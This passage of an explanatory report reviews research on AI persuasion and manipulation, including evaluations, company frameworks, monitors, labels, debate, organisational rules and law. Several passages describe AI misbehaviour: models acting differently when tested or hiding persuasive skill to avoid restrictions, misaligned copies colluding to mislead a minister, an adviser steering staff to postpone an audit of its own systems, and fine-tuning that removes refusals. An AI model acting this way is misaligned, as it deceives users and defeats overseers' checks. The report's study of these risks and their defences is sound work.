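Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on these topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried nearly every time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in only 35% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's rate dropped to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences that described a research study and urged the model to try hard, and to about 25% when they let the model reason for longer before replying. The rate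 had also varied widely between earlier versions of Gemini, so a good result for one version is weak evidence that the next will do well.

This test needs no human volunteers, so researchers can use topics that would be unacceptable in an experiment on people. But it can't show whether anyone would believe the model. It also provides little evidence about whether a model that refuses to recruit terrorists would manipulate people about their savings.

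### Testing models in many situations

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings to see whether some models are simply more manipulative than others. In one setting, the model sold a product to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions, and a program checked each answer against the product's true specification. In others, the model bargained over tokens, argued for a false claim before a jury of AI systems, or sat on a committee while secretly tied to one candidate.

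The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of settings. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales task.

With only six models, a single correlation means little, because even two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero (1 / √5). An average over ten pairs is more reliable, and one this close to zero is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to manipulate. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that was honest when tested as a salesman will also be honest on a committee.

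The causes of manipulation differed too. Where models could gain by misstating facts, they did so mostly when the truth would hurt their case, such as when the product had a known defect. Where they could gain by misrepresenting what they would do, instructions and rewards mattered more. Zaman and colleagues predicted that a sixth setting would follow the second pattern, and it did for all six models. In that setting, a model sorted somebody's email under secret instructions to bury messages on one subject, though Claude almost never buried them.

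This is a useful warning against relying on one test. But the targets were other AI systems, scripted characters or an inbox, so nobody knows how many people the same behaviour would have fooled.

### Simulated users and Reddit arguments

An AI can also play the user in longer conversations, replacing a human volunteer. Akbulut and colleagues created simulated participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate them, 64.5% of its replies were manipulative, compared with 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. The simulation correctly showed that explicit instructions led to more manipulation, but it overstated both rates, which were less than half as high with real people.

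Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring efficacy. A language model simulating a user can produce text saying it was persuaded, but it has no savings to lose or friends to consult.

In OpenAI's Reddit test, which Linch describes, contractors rated the models' written arguments against those people had posted. This compares models with humans at low cost, but it leaves out conversation, where AI has had its largest effects. Percentiles also become uninformative near the top, because once a model beats 99% of human arguments, the next version can barely score higher, even if it is far more persuasive.

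### What researchers can't ethically measure

In the most serious cases, an AI would persuade someone to join a violent group, stop taking a necessary medicine or hand over their savings. No ethics committee should let researchers measure how often an AI succeeds at these by trying it on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would be harmful in another setting, such as buying more of a risky investment, and made sure nobody lost real savings.

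Experiments may greatly overstate or understate the danger of real manipulation. People may resist much harder when they have a lot to lose, which would make the real danger smaller than the experiments suggest. But real manipulators can also lie freely, choose people in a crisis and spend months on them, all of which researchers have to limit. Researchers also have to correct any false beliefs before anyone can see how long they last.

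Even if researchers were allowed to test whether a model could persuade volunteers to do something dangerous, the test could miss rare successes. If none of 1,000 volunteers did it, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million conversations. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Records of real use, such as the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, can fill part of this gap, but they reveal harm only after release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may do this more often than the company believes. A model with hidden aims could easily avoid restrictions by seeming unpersuasive in a test.

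### How companies decide what is too persuasive

Several AI companies have written frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches the manipulation threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

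The threshold includes no number. Gemini 3 Pro raised the share of people who changed sides about the two funds from 35% to 65%, which many people would call a substantial change. Whether such a model crosses the threshold then depends on whether severe harm would follow outside the experiment. Experiments of this kind can't settle that, so evaluators have to forecast it.

Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of new models on the methods of the 10,101-person study. But in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explained that the framework focuses on harmful outcomes because its purpose is to track abilities. A model could therefore use manipulative techniques constantly and stay below the threshold if they rarely worked.

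Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone uses the model to do harm. An AI that manipulated its developers for its own ends would fall under a separate part of the framework, which is meant to detect models that can evade oversight. That part mentions stealth and situational awareness but sets no threshold for persuasive skill, although an AI might depend on that skill if it needed a gatekeeper's consent.

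When deciding whether to release a model, Google may consider what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's model adds less risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google says that some of its precautions lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

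In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking. A rewrite prompted by hacking is not evidence that OpenAI has reconsidered persuasion. OpenAI's wider approach, which it set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, relies on alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful output, and monitoring.

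Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2024 safety policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. Its August 2026 risk report lists two updated thresholds, which concern automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

There is a reasonable case for leaving persuasion out of these frameworks. A pathogen can kill people before anyone responds, whereas most persuasion works slowly and other people can argue back. Google gives a similar reason for requiring only moderate protection against theft of a highly manipulative model. The case is weaker when an assistant influences a few officials in private, because nobody else would know to argue back.

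### What the companies' tests have found

Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro show how hard such tests are to interpret. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model manipulated more often than earlier versions but saw no evidence that it was more effective. On average, the odds that it would make someone change sides were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the uncertainty was so large that the difference could have been chance. Kowal and colleagues think the new model probably was more effective, and that Google tested too few people to establish it.

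A rough calculation shows how many people a clear answer requires. Suppose the old model makes 35% of people change sides and the new one 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed for each model is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 370

Only about half the participants start on the side the model opposes, so the developer has to recruit about 750 for each model. To detect a rise of 5 points instead of 10, it would need about 2,900. Because results differ by subject and country, it would have to repeat the test for each combination that mattered. A developer that releases a new version every few months will be tempted to run a smaller test and report that it found no significant increase.

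Other developers have begun to run their own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on manipulation, which includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

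### Accuracy instructions and refusals

The simplest limit is to tell the model to be truthful. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut GPT-4o's success at promoting the theories by about two thirds. The DeepMind study suggests that such an instruction is less useful when the model isn't defending a falsehood. In the chats without manipulation instructions, Gemini was told not to invent information or deceive, but it still changed many more minds about policy and finance than the cards did.

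This makes sense, because there is a good, honest case for either fund. The instruction stops a persuader from inventing a past return, but not from describing the risky fund's best year at length and mentioning its worst one briefly. It also works only if it stays in place. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes some of the instructions itself, and a dishonest business would leave this one out.

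Training a model to refuse is harder for a customer to undo. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can nearly eliminate a model's attempts to persuade people of the most extreme things. But both models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories and of requests about undermining human control.

Refusals work best when the request is recognisably harmful. Requests to recommend one book over another, or to write a message asking an employee to renew a contract, don't look harmful. A model that refused all persuasion wouldn't need to recognise which requests are harmful, but it would also refuse to help a charity raise money or to talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines.

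A determined user can also remove refusals by training the model further on harmful examples. When Kowal and colleagues did this to GPT-4o, its refusal rate on the worst topics fell from between 10% and 40% to almost zero. They used a service OpenAI sells to customers for adapting the model, so they did not need to steal it.

### Shorter and slower replies

A developer could also restrict how much a model writes and how fast. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at a human debater's length and pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This is some of the best evidence for any safeguard, because the researchers assigned the limit at random and the limit worked without anyone having to recognise manipulation.

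But the slowed AI kept about 70% of its effect. The limit would also make the model worse at nearly all its other uses, since someone who asks it to explain a contract wants more than 55 words after waiting a minute and a half. A company that adopted the limit alone would lose customers. It might be practical for narrower uses, such as chatbots that contact voters, who haven't asked for a long answer.

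The experiment covered single conversations. An AI companion that sends short messages all day could present as many claims in a week as an unrestricted model does in an hour, and nobody has tested whether a limit would help in that case.

### Changing what the model learns from

Williams and colleagues showed in experiments with simulated users that models trained on users' immediate approval can learn to flatter and mislead the people most susceptible to it. Developers can avoid this by giving less weight to a user's immediate reaction and more to whether the model's advice was accurate or the user was still glad of it a month later.

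The evidence that training on approval encourages models to manipulate people is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedies. No published experiment compares two otherwise identical commercial models, one trained on approval and one not, to see which manipulates real people more. The alternatives to training on approval also have faults. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested sometimes favoured the riskier reply, and a person whom a model has misled may still be pleased a month later.

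Better training would mainly reduce manipulation that nobody intended. A model with no tendency to flatter can still follow a customer's instruction to sell a bad investment.

### Monitoring conversations

After release, a developer can have another AI look for manipulation in real conversations and then warn the user, block the reply or close the account responsible. The judge in the DeepMind study gives an idea of how well this might work. On clear examples, it found 93.8% of the manipulative replies, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged were manipulative. Together with its overall accuracy of 94.8%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the replies that weren't manipulative.

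That error rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, the judge would correctly flag 94 out of every 100,000 replies and wrongly flag about 4,600. Only one flag in 50 would be right, so a developer that blocked every flagged reply would mostly block replies that weren't manipulative.

Flags are more useful for finding a customer whose chatbot manipulates people often. Out of 200 replies, a chatbot that never manipulated anyone would get about 9 flags, while one that manipulated in 30% of its replies would get about 63. A developer could easily tell these apart, but would probably miss a chatbot that manipulated only one person.

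The judge did far worse on borderline cases, where it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what manipulation looks like, so their labels are not a reliable standard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople.

This monitor would miss almost all persuasion that relies on selected truths, because none of the eight techniques it looks for involves leaving something out. Velez and colleagues suggest asking repeated questions, which could help if the developer asked them both with and without the customer's instructions. Comparing the answers should reveal a slant introduced by the customer, but not one that the model acquired in training, since that would appear in both sets.

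### Models that anyone can download

Speed limits, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without these controls. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing the weights may also let people remove the safeguards trained into a model.

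An open model need not be large to be persuasive. In the 2025 political experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once researchers used a reward model to choose its replies. A campaign or a fraudster could do the same without any company seeing the conversations. Testing before release matters most for open models, because the developer can't recall them once people have copied them.

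## Protecting people, organisations and public decisions

People need defences that work whichever model they encounter, because the safeguards a developer builds into a model don't protect them if someone removes those safeguards or if the model has a hidden aim that the developer never found.

### Labels and disclosures

The simplest defence is to tell people that a message comes from an AI, in the hope that they will read it more critically. Some early results were encouraging. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But people's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness may not match how much it changes their minds.

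Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels change a message's effect on people's views in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people saw a label saying an expert AI had written it, some saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by about 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that rise, even though about 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

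Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in live conversations, but also showing people its instructions did. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It shifted their views by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Their views shifted by 6.3 points.

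The AI label probably failed because people already knew they had been talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% did. But the instructions revealed what the campaign wanted and that it had meant to hide this.

Disclosing instructions has weaknesses too. People may stop reading the notice after seeing it many times. A dishonest campaign can also publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest disclosure wouldn't expose a misaligned AI, because its hidden aim doesn't appear in its instructions.

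### Warnings and practice

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that told people only that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political views by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

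A warning that halved the effect of all persuasion would also halve the changes of mind that are for the better. Some evidence suggests that warnings are more selective. In one version of the experiment in *Just the facts*, researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and the conversations worked about as well as usual. With 132 people in that version, the researchers would probably have noticed if the effect had halved, but they could have missed a smaller loss.

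The two sets of experiments used different warnings and different subjects, so they don't establish that warnings make people discount slanted arguments but not strong evidence. It would be very good news if warnings worked this way. A better test would give the same warning to people who then heard either true or false claims about the same topic.

Practising beforehand may help people recognise manipulation. An approach called inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that ran 90-second inoculation videos as YouTube adverts, reaching about 5.4 million people for roughly five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model being trained and were then harder to persuade in three realistic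 scenarios. The study did not establish whether they had learned to tell harmful persuasion from helpful persuasion.

However, recognising a technique and resisting it may be separate skills. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or used other manipulative tactics. A separate AI monitored the conversation. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor warnings that people had to answer in writing made a significant difference.

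Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking of the different warnings is uncertain. In every group, the typical participant flagged none of the manipulative messages. The simple warnings made people follow less of the chatbot's advice but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting what was wrong with it.

The warnings might work less well in everyday use, where manipulation is presumably rarer than in an experiment designed to include it. Most alerts would then be false alarms, and people would learn to ignore them.

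### Correction afterwards

Correction can work very well. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation more than reversed the false beliefs. But somebody first has to discover the deception and know whom it reached. A company that found a slanted chatbot on its service could use its records to contact the people affected, but a fraudster running an open model has no reason to do this. Correction also comes too late for someone who has already voted or sent the money.

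*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill at judging it, so they would need an honest AI to correct each new falsehood.

### A second AI that checks the first

People could ask a second AI to check what the first one tells them. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes, since a checker that shares an error will approve it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

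*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model checks another's answers, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 1% of false claims, and the checker would catch 90% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and the checker would catch 58%. With a correlation of 0.26, it would catch 67%.

Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to infer which claims each model accepted. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Choosing a checker from another family should therefore help a little, but in practice differences in accuracy mattered more. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the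 activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Shared errors can be much more common on harder questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

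3 / (1 + 2*r*)

Three people whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 provide the equivalent of about 2.1 independent opinions, but the three AI systems provide only 1.2. Someone who gets the same answer from all three systems has learned little more than from asking one.

AI checkers may become less useful as AI persuaders improve, because the two may increasingly make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

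Models that share an aim would be more dangerous than models that share a flaw. Two copies of a misaligned model might answer every test question honestly and check each other's work well, then both mislead a minister about the one law that would restrict them. The average correlation between their errors could still look reassuringly low, because neither would have had a reason to lie on almost all the questions used to measure it.

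A user can catch some errors by asking an AI separately about a claim and its opposite. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. But an AI that lies consistently will accept the false claim, reject the true one and pass the test.

### Debates between AI systems

People can have two AI systems argue for opposite answers and then decide for themselves, rather than asking a second AI for its verdict. Researchers proposed such debates for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one against an opponent with a reason to point out errors.

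Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser did the most damage when it contradicted people who were right, only 49% of whom still gave the right answer afterwards.

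In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. That is a real gain, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% people would get by guessing. When the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

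Weaker AI models would be cheaper than the human judges, but they gained much less from debate. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Debate also doesn't remove the influence of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate did better than other methods of supervision, but all the methods, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

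In these experiments, one system always had the job of defending the true answer. If both systems were aimed at convincing people of the false one, the system assigned to the true answer could argue badly. The audience might then be more confident than if it had heard one adviser, because it would think it had heard both sides. And if both systems lacked the same fact, neither would mention it. Debate is a promising defence when the systems really oppose each other, but the audience usually can't verify that they do.

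### Rules for organisations

An organisation has an advantage over an individual because it can require more than one person to agree to a decision. The table shows where five ordinary rules would hinder an AI adviser that persuades one employee to renew a computing contract, another to approve more storage and a manager to postpone an audit.

| Rule | What it interrupts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
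| A waiting period | The manager can't postpone the audit on the day the adviser suggests it | The adviser keeps making its case during the wait, or presents the matter as an emergency |
| Approval by several people | Persuading one employee no longer renews the contract | Everyone reads the same summary, written by the adviser |
| Independent sources | The employee checks the need for storage against the original usage records | The adviser chose or prepared the records |
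| Separate advisers | Someone with no link to the first adviser argues for holding the audit on time | Both advisers rely on the same model |
| Verified identity | A message in the finance director's name has no force until she confirms it on a known number | The adviser has persuaded the real finance director |

Banks and governments have long used rules like these against human fraud, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against a persuasive AI. The case for them rests on indirect evidence and on reasoning about how they would work.

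Waiting should help because persuasion fades, but the follow-up surveys were done months after the contests, so they don't show how much it fades in the few days an organisation can wait. A short wait probably helps most by giving someone time to consult a colleague or look at the original documents. The manager shouldn't spend that time discussing the audit with the adviser.

When several people must approve a request, their independence matters more than their number. Suppose each of three managers has a 30% chance of approving a harmful request. If their judgements are independent, all three will approve it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all rely on the adviser's summary, it may well mislead all three together, and the figure could be close to 30%. Each manager should therefore look at some of the evidence directly and record a decision before they meet. Carro and colleagues found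 a further reason for this. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered members gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

Verifying identity, for example by calling a known number, is the most straightforward defence because it doesn't require anyone to judge an argument. It would stop an AI that invents a colleague, much as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident invented online identities. But it can't help when a real colleague sincerely passes on what the AI has told them.

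Even together, the five rules might not expose the adviser's plan. The contract may be worth renewing and the extra storage may be useful, so careful people could approve both. Only someone who sees all the requests can detect the plan. An organisation could ask one person to review all the adviser's suggestions, including those that staff refused, and look for a common beneficiary. That person shouldn't use the adviser to compile the list of suggestions.

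These safeguards take time, so it makes sense to keep the strictest ones for decisions that are hard to reverse or that reduce oversight. An employee can book a meeting room on an AI's advice without a second signature, but postponing an audit of the computer systems the AI runs on should require one.

### What the law covers

Individuals and organisations can protect only themselves, so some protection depends on public rules. Several such rules were in force by late 2026, but few addressed persuasion directly.

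| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative AI practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of chatbots must ensure that users know they are talking to an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign must assess and limit serious risks, including harmful manipulation | Voluntary |
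| New York's law on AI companions | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Applies since November 2025 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | Applies since January 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation. It covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It can apply to a technique that distorts people's behaviour even if the company didn't intend this, which matters for models that learn to manipulate by accident. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that it applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". It doesn't cover manipulation that causes process harm but leaves the person no worse off.

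The condition would probably also exclude the chatbot that sold sponsored books, because picking a different novel harms nobody very much. But if an assistant steered ten million people into overpaying by €2 each, they would lose €20 million in total, even though no single customer would have suffered significantly. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that the losses should be added together.

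Akbulut and colleagues say that the Code of Practice, like Google's framework, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so both might give little weight to attempts that fail.

Enforcement is likely to be difficult. To use Article 5 against a chatbot, a regulator has to connect a technique to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision to serious harm. The conversations are private, and many victims don't know that anything happened. A randomised test like the book experiment could show that a chatbot steers its users, but not that it harmed a particular one. The European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use that power. California's law lets injured users sue, so enforcement there doesn't rely entirely on a regulator.

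The two American laws focus more on suicide and confusion about whether the companion is human than on persuasion. Reminders that the companion is an AI may help a user who believes it is conscious. But they probably do little to weaken its influence on someone who already knows it is an AI, since AI labels failed to do so in the experiments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify political ads, name the sponsor and explain any targeting that uses personal data. The rules don't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign's chatbot to disclose who is paying for it and what it has been told to argue.

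Velez and colleagues found that hidden arguments had little effect in their experiment, so they expect that a company would have to persuade openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could easily notice this because it was off topic, but a slanted answer to a question they had asked would be harder to notice.

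### Whether such rules would suppress argument

People have good reason to be wary of laws against manipulation. Charities, opposition parties and public health campaigns all try to persuade, and any of them might use a chatbot to do it. Officials with the power to punish "manipulative" arguments might first target arguments against the government.

Even honest officials would find the line hard to draw, as the experts and laypeople who labelled borderline replies for Google DeepMind did. A rule that AI must tell the truth has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what is true. Barnes warns in *Risks from AI persuasion* that it will be hard to ensure truthfulness without locking in existing biases and assumptions. For example, an AI that had to follow the official account in the 1960s would have talked people out of believing in the CIA's MKUltra experiments, which were real.

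Disclosure rules can also burden legitimate persuaders. When people saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties. Some of this may have been a fair reaction to the chatbot being told to conceal its goal. But a vaccination campaign that disclosed its purpose might also persuade fewer people, and its critics could keep using anonymous accounts that disclosed nothing.

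The alternative is to let people judge arguments for themselves, as free societies mostly do with human speech. That works less well when the speaker is an assistant that people consult all day and have mostly stopped checking. If someone receives ten manipulative messages a year among thousands of useful ones, and has a 90% chance of catching each, they will still miss at least one in about two years out of three (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The listeners in the contests seem to have been far less alert than that.

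Individual vigilance isn't enough where people rely heavily on AI, but this doesn't justify letting officials judge arguments. Many of the most useful rules don't require that. A regulator can check whether a chatbot's published instructions match its real ones without deciding whether an argument it makes for a tax cut is sound, and a ministry can require a second signature whatever the decision is about. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does require a judgement about technique. Its significant-harm condition lets through a lot of manipulation, but it also protects a lot of ordinary argument. Loosening the condition would be safer for money and health, where harm is easier to measure, than for politics, where the government deciding what counts as manipulation may also run its own chatbot.
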